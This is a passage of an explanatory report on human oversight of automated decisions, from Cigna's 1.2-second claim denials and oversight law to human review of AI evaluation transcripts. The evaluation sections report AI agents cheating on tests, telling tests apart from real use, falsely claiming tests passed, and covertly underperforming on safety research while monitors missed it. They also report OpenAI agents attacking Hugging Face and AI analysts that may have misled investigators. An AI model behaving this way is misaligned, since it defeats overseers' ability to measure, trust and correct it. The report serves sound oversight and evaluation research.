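None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and EU governments agreed to postpone it. The duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

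Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must find. An agency could train its staff, install a stop button and warn everyone about automation bias without ever learning that its reviewers miss most of the wrong decisions. It could find this out by planting known errors among the cases, but the article does not require that.

### A second per insurance claim

American insurers have long relied on doctors to approve denials of claims for treatment that the insurer considers medically unnecessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the largest insurers. A program called PxDx compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged pairs that were not on an approved list. Doctors then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, they denied more than 300,000 claims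 over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, while at four minutes each they would take 20,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that reviewers did not open the patients' files and could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds.

Cigna called the report misleading and said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, more than a decade old, that matched billing codes and did not use AI. The company said it used PxDx only for certain low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had received them, so nobody went without care as a result. Cigna also said that most claims that went through PxDx were paid automatically.

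This is partly persuasive, because a program can compare two codes almost instantly and a doctor who repeats the comparison adds little. But a mismatch may have a good explanation in the patient's file, and finding it would be the main reason to involve a doctor. One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, had to appeal for months before an outside reviewer made Cigna pay for a vitamin D test that had shown he was severely deficient.

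California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If an insurer uses software in its reviews, the software must also take account of the individual patient and cannot rely only on data about groups.

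The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program is too simple to count as AI. It also covers reviews that take place after treatment. The reviewer must consider specified evidence rather than just sign off, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. It generally doesn't cover health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

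Other states have chosen different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review claims from using an automated system to make denial decisions, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. To test whether insurers comply, regulators could compare the times of consecutive denials, as ProPublica did, and check whether the reviewer opened the file.

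### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He found that the policies assume people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it appropriately, although most of the research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.

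If Green is right, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because it can make a flawed system easier to defend. Suppose an agency wants to use a program that wrongly rejects many benefit claims. The agency might have to show that the program is accurate enough if no human were involved, but under the rule it can reply that a caseworker makes the final decision, and put the program into use without fixing it.

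In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, even though its developer kept the method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges could disregard the score.

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame. When a wrong decision comes to light, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker who approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The caseworker may not have chosen the program, been able to see how it works or had time to check it.

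This objection applies much less to the lawyers in Charlotin's database, because they usually decide whether to use AI, can look up every case and can ask for more time. Cigna's doctors and Poland's clerks worked with a system and a workload that others had chosen.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and decide whether to approve it. This would probably have stopped a process that gave reviewers 1.2 seconds per case. But it would be slow, and agencies could still produce weak evidence that nobody had the expertise to challenge.

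### What a named person is still good for

One reply to Green is that a named decision-maker has value even if they catch few errors. Someone who loses a benefit then knows whose decision to challenge, and can demand reasons from a person who must give them. A professional who signs carelessly can also lose their licence, a penalty no one can impose on a program.

An appeal can also succeed where the first review failed. The person affected knows their own circumstances and can point out what the program got wrong, so the second reviewer knows what to check. In 2023, patients in America's private Medicare plans appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval of treatment, according to the health research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

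Those figures also show the weakness of relying on appeals. Fewer than one denial in ten was reversed, because nearly nine in ten were never appealed. The appealed denials may have been the most obviously wrong, so the rest might not have been overturned as often, but some patients who didn't appeal probably gave up on care that their insurer should have covered. Doctors signed Cigna's denials too, and ProPublica reported that the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one type of denial.

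Penalties also come late and do not always fall on the person at fault. Flycatcher's opponent lost its case because of its lawyer's conduct. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge could distinguish between them because there was a record of who had done what.

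The reply is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for each decision, but it does not address Green's point about detection. An agency still has to measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch. If it gives them too little time to read the files, the manager who set the workload should answer for the mistakes, along with whoever signed the decisions.

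## Human reading in the evaluation of AI models

Organisations that test AI models mostly grade them with a program that gives each model hundreds of tasks and reports the share it passed. This is cheap and easy to repeat. Evaluators still read some of the model's work, because a pass rate does not show how the model passed or why it failed.

Many of these tests now involve agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. A transcript records the agent's instructions, its messages, the commands it gave and the results. The UK's AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts in its tests, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

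### What evaluators look for

Sometimes an agent passes a test without solving the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave an agent programming tasks from public software projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that in several runs the agent found the original programmer's solution online. METR found this by checking the agent's work by hand, and excluded those runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in tests and to tell a test from real use.

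A model's failure at a task can also mislead evaluators. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. A model that refuses a hacking task may still be able to do it, so an evaluator who counts the refusal as a failure could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

Evaluators also read transcripts to find out whether worrying behaviour is real. If an agent reports that its program passed every test when the tests never ran, it may have lied or misread an error message. A reader can look at what the agent saw and wrote before it made the claim. People can also notice things that automated checks overlook. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI says staff noticed a model putting less effort into some work, and that its automated monitors mostly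 missed this behaviour.

### Choosing and reading transcripts

AISI advises evaluators to read at least a few transcripts by hand, and suggests choosing them by length or by whether the agent passed. For example, if a passing transcript is unusually short, the agent may have taken a shortcut. But to estimate how common a problem is, evaluators need a random sample of passing transcripts and another of failing ones.

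*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what the reading should establish, then checking that the transcripts contain the information needed. Evaluators then write a rubric. They start with a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, read some transcripts, and narrow the question to specific conditions. Finally, they test the rubric on transcripts they did not use to write it.

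*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a rubric that grades refusals on four levels, from the agent earnestly trying to solve the task to the agent repeatedly refusing and never attempting it. If evaluators change what a grade means, they should update the written rubric so that people and programs still follow the same rules. A second person should also grade part of the sample independently.

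Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 different tasks and passes 400. Evaluators read 40 random passes and find cheating in 6 (15%). They also read 60 random failures and find 3 (5%) where a missing file made the task impossible. This suggests about 60 of the 400 passes were unearned and about 30 of the 600 failures came from broken tasks. The agent therefore earned about 340 passes on 970 working tasks, or 35% instead of 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passes with cheating runs from about 7% to 29%, so the corrected pass rate could be from about 29% to 38%.

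LLM judges can grade the transcripts that nobody has time to read, but their reliability varies. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared several judges with human graders. Almost all were more likely to flag a transcript if people had found a more serious problem in it. However, a judge that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures could hardly tell faulty transcripts from sound ones. *Seven simple steps* found that some judges continued the agent's task instead of grading it. It recommends requiring judges to cite line numbers, which reduces false claims and makes the remaining claims easier for people to check.

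A published evaluation should state how many transcripts it produced, how evaluators chose the ones they read, and how many of those a second person also read. Releasing the transcripts would let outsiders check the grades, but is not yet standard. Of the 24 AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

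### Code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automated tests of AI-written code with people's judgement of the same code. The tests check whether a change to a program works, but a project's maintainers also have to understand the change and look after it for years.

| | 2025 comparison | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| AI models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five models from 2024 and 2025 |
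| Reviewers | METR staff | Four maintainers of the projects |
| AI-written changes reviewed | 15, of which 4 had passed the tests | 296 |
| Judged acceptable | None | Roughly half of those that passed the tests, after an adjustment |

In the 2025 comparison, the agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read four passing changes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one. The original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves.

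Four changes is a very small sample, and the staff did not maintain either project. Both projects also had very high standards for documentation and testing, so the agent's code might have been acceptable in others.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of 500 real problems from open-source software. METR did not tell the maintainers reviewing the changes who wrote each one, and it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier.

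The maintainers accepted 68% of those human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

The 68% figure is a reason for caution about relying on one reviewer. Perhaps the maintainers had different tastes from the people who first accepted the changes, or the projects' standards had changed. The figure is also imprecise, because 47 changes give a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty. But this uncertainty cannot explain the whole gap, because even if the true figure were 54%, the models would still score about 15 points lower with the maintainers.

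Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models made fewer serious mistakes. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that many changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and had only quality problems. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

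The choice of grader greatly affects METR's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests were used to grade its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers graded it.

The models may have been capable of writing acceptable code despite these results. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

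### How professionals graded GDPval

Business plans and slide decks are harder to test automatically than code. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore had professionals grade work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A professional from the relevant occupation read the task and its reference files, ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models, and explained the ranking. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour.

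Removing the labels did not fully hide who had done the work. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. These clues could have influenced a grader with a strong opinion about AI.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the person's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between them. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two professionals and 65.7% between a professional and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

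Two graders who picked a winner at random would agree about half the time. The professionals agreed with each other about 21 points more often than that, and the automated grader agreed with them about 16 points more often. The automated grader is therefore further behind a second professional than it looks from the raw agreement rates.

The automated grader agreed less with professionals on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for the professionals. GDPval-AA, a later version run by the company Artificial Analysis, nevertheless uses a language model to compare outputs, which makes it practical to test many more models.

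The professionals' explanations showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers told it to check its files carefully, including by looking at images of the pages. This removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised the share of comparisons it won by 5 percentage points.

### What reports on new models disclose

Whether evaluators notice cheating can completely change the result of a test. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon:

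| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. In its report, METR does not state how many transcripts people read, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases of cheating a person confirmed or estimate how many went undetected. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

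METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a clearer account of how people and programs divided the reading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine. Albergotti's *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (2026) compares the transcripts' total length to that of 10,000 novels. At six hours per novel, three people working full-time would need about ten years to read that much.

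The investigators instead had AI agents analyse the transcripts and pick out a few passages for people to inspect. The AI analysts were much less reliable than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One described an agent's use of stolen login details without making clear that the agent was acting maliciously.

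The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but it ran to more than a thousand pages, and short passages were hard to understand out of context. METR thinks human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

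Better tools might make such checks easier. In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, a free program that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and compare their interpretation with the transcript.

### When the reviewer knows less than the model

More time to read will not help a reviewer who cannot recognise the error. A programmer can follow every line of a proposed change and still not know that it will cause problems in another part of the software. As models become more capable, evaluators will meet this problem in more subjects, including some where few people are qualified to judge the work.

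Researchers can test an aid for reviewers on questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't. The aid helps if reviewers who have it choose the experts' answer more often than reviewers who don't.

Critiques written by AI have given some of the better results. In a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, they helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code and reported in 2024 that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

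Another aid is debate, in which two experts or AI models argue for different answers and a less informed person decides between them. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% after hearing one person argue for a single answer. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debates between AI models raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%.

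In both experiments, however, the judges knew less than the debaters only because they could not see the text. The debaters could quote from it, but quotes would help much less if the judge could read the evidence and not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but had mixed results when the judge had the same information and was only less capable.

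Letting people question the AI may also help. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people working without it. Recchia's freelancers, who researched GPT-4's answers online instead, did no better than GPT-4.

None of these experiments shows that an aid works when no human expert knows the answer, because the researchers needed correct answers to score the reviewers. For such questions, evaluators need evidence that does not depend on anyone's impression of the text, such as a formal proof that a program can check or an experiment that another laboratory can repeat. They can also plant errors in work they have verified this way, to find out which aids help reviewers. A reviewer who misses most of these errors should not be the only check on the model's work in that subject.
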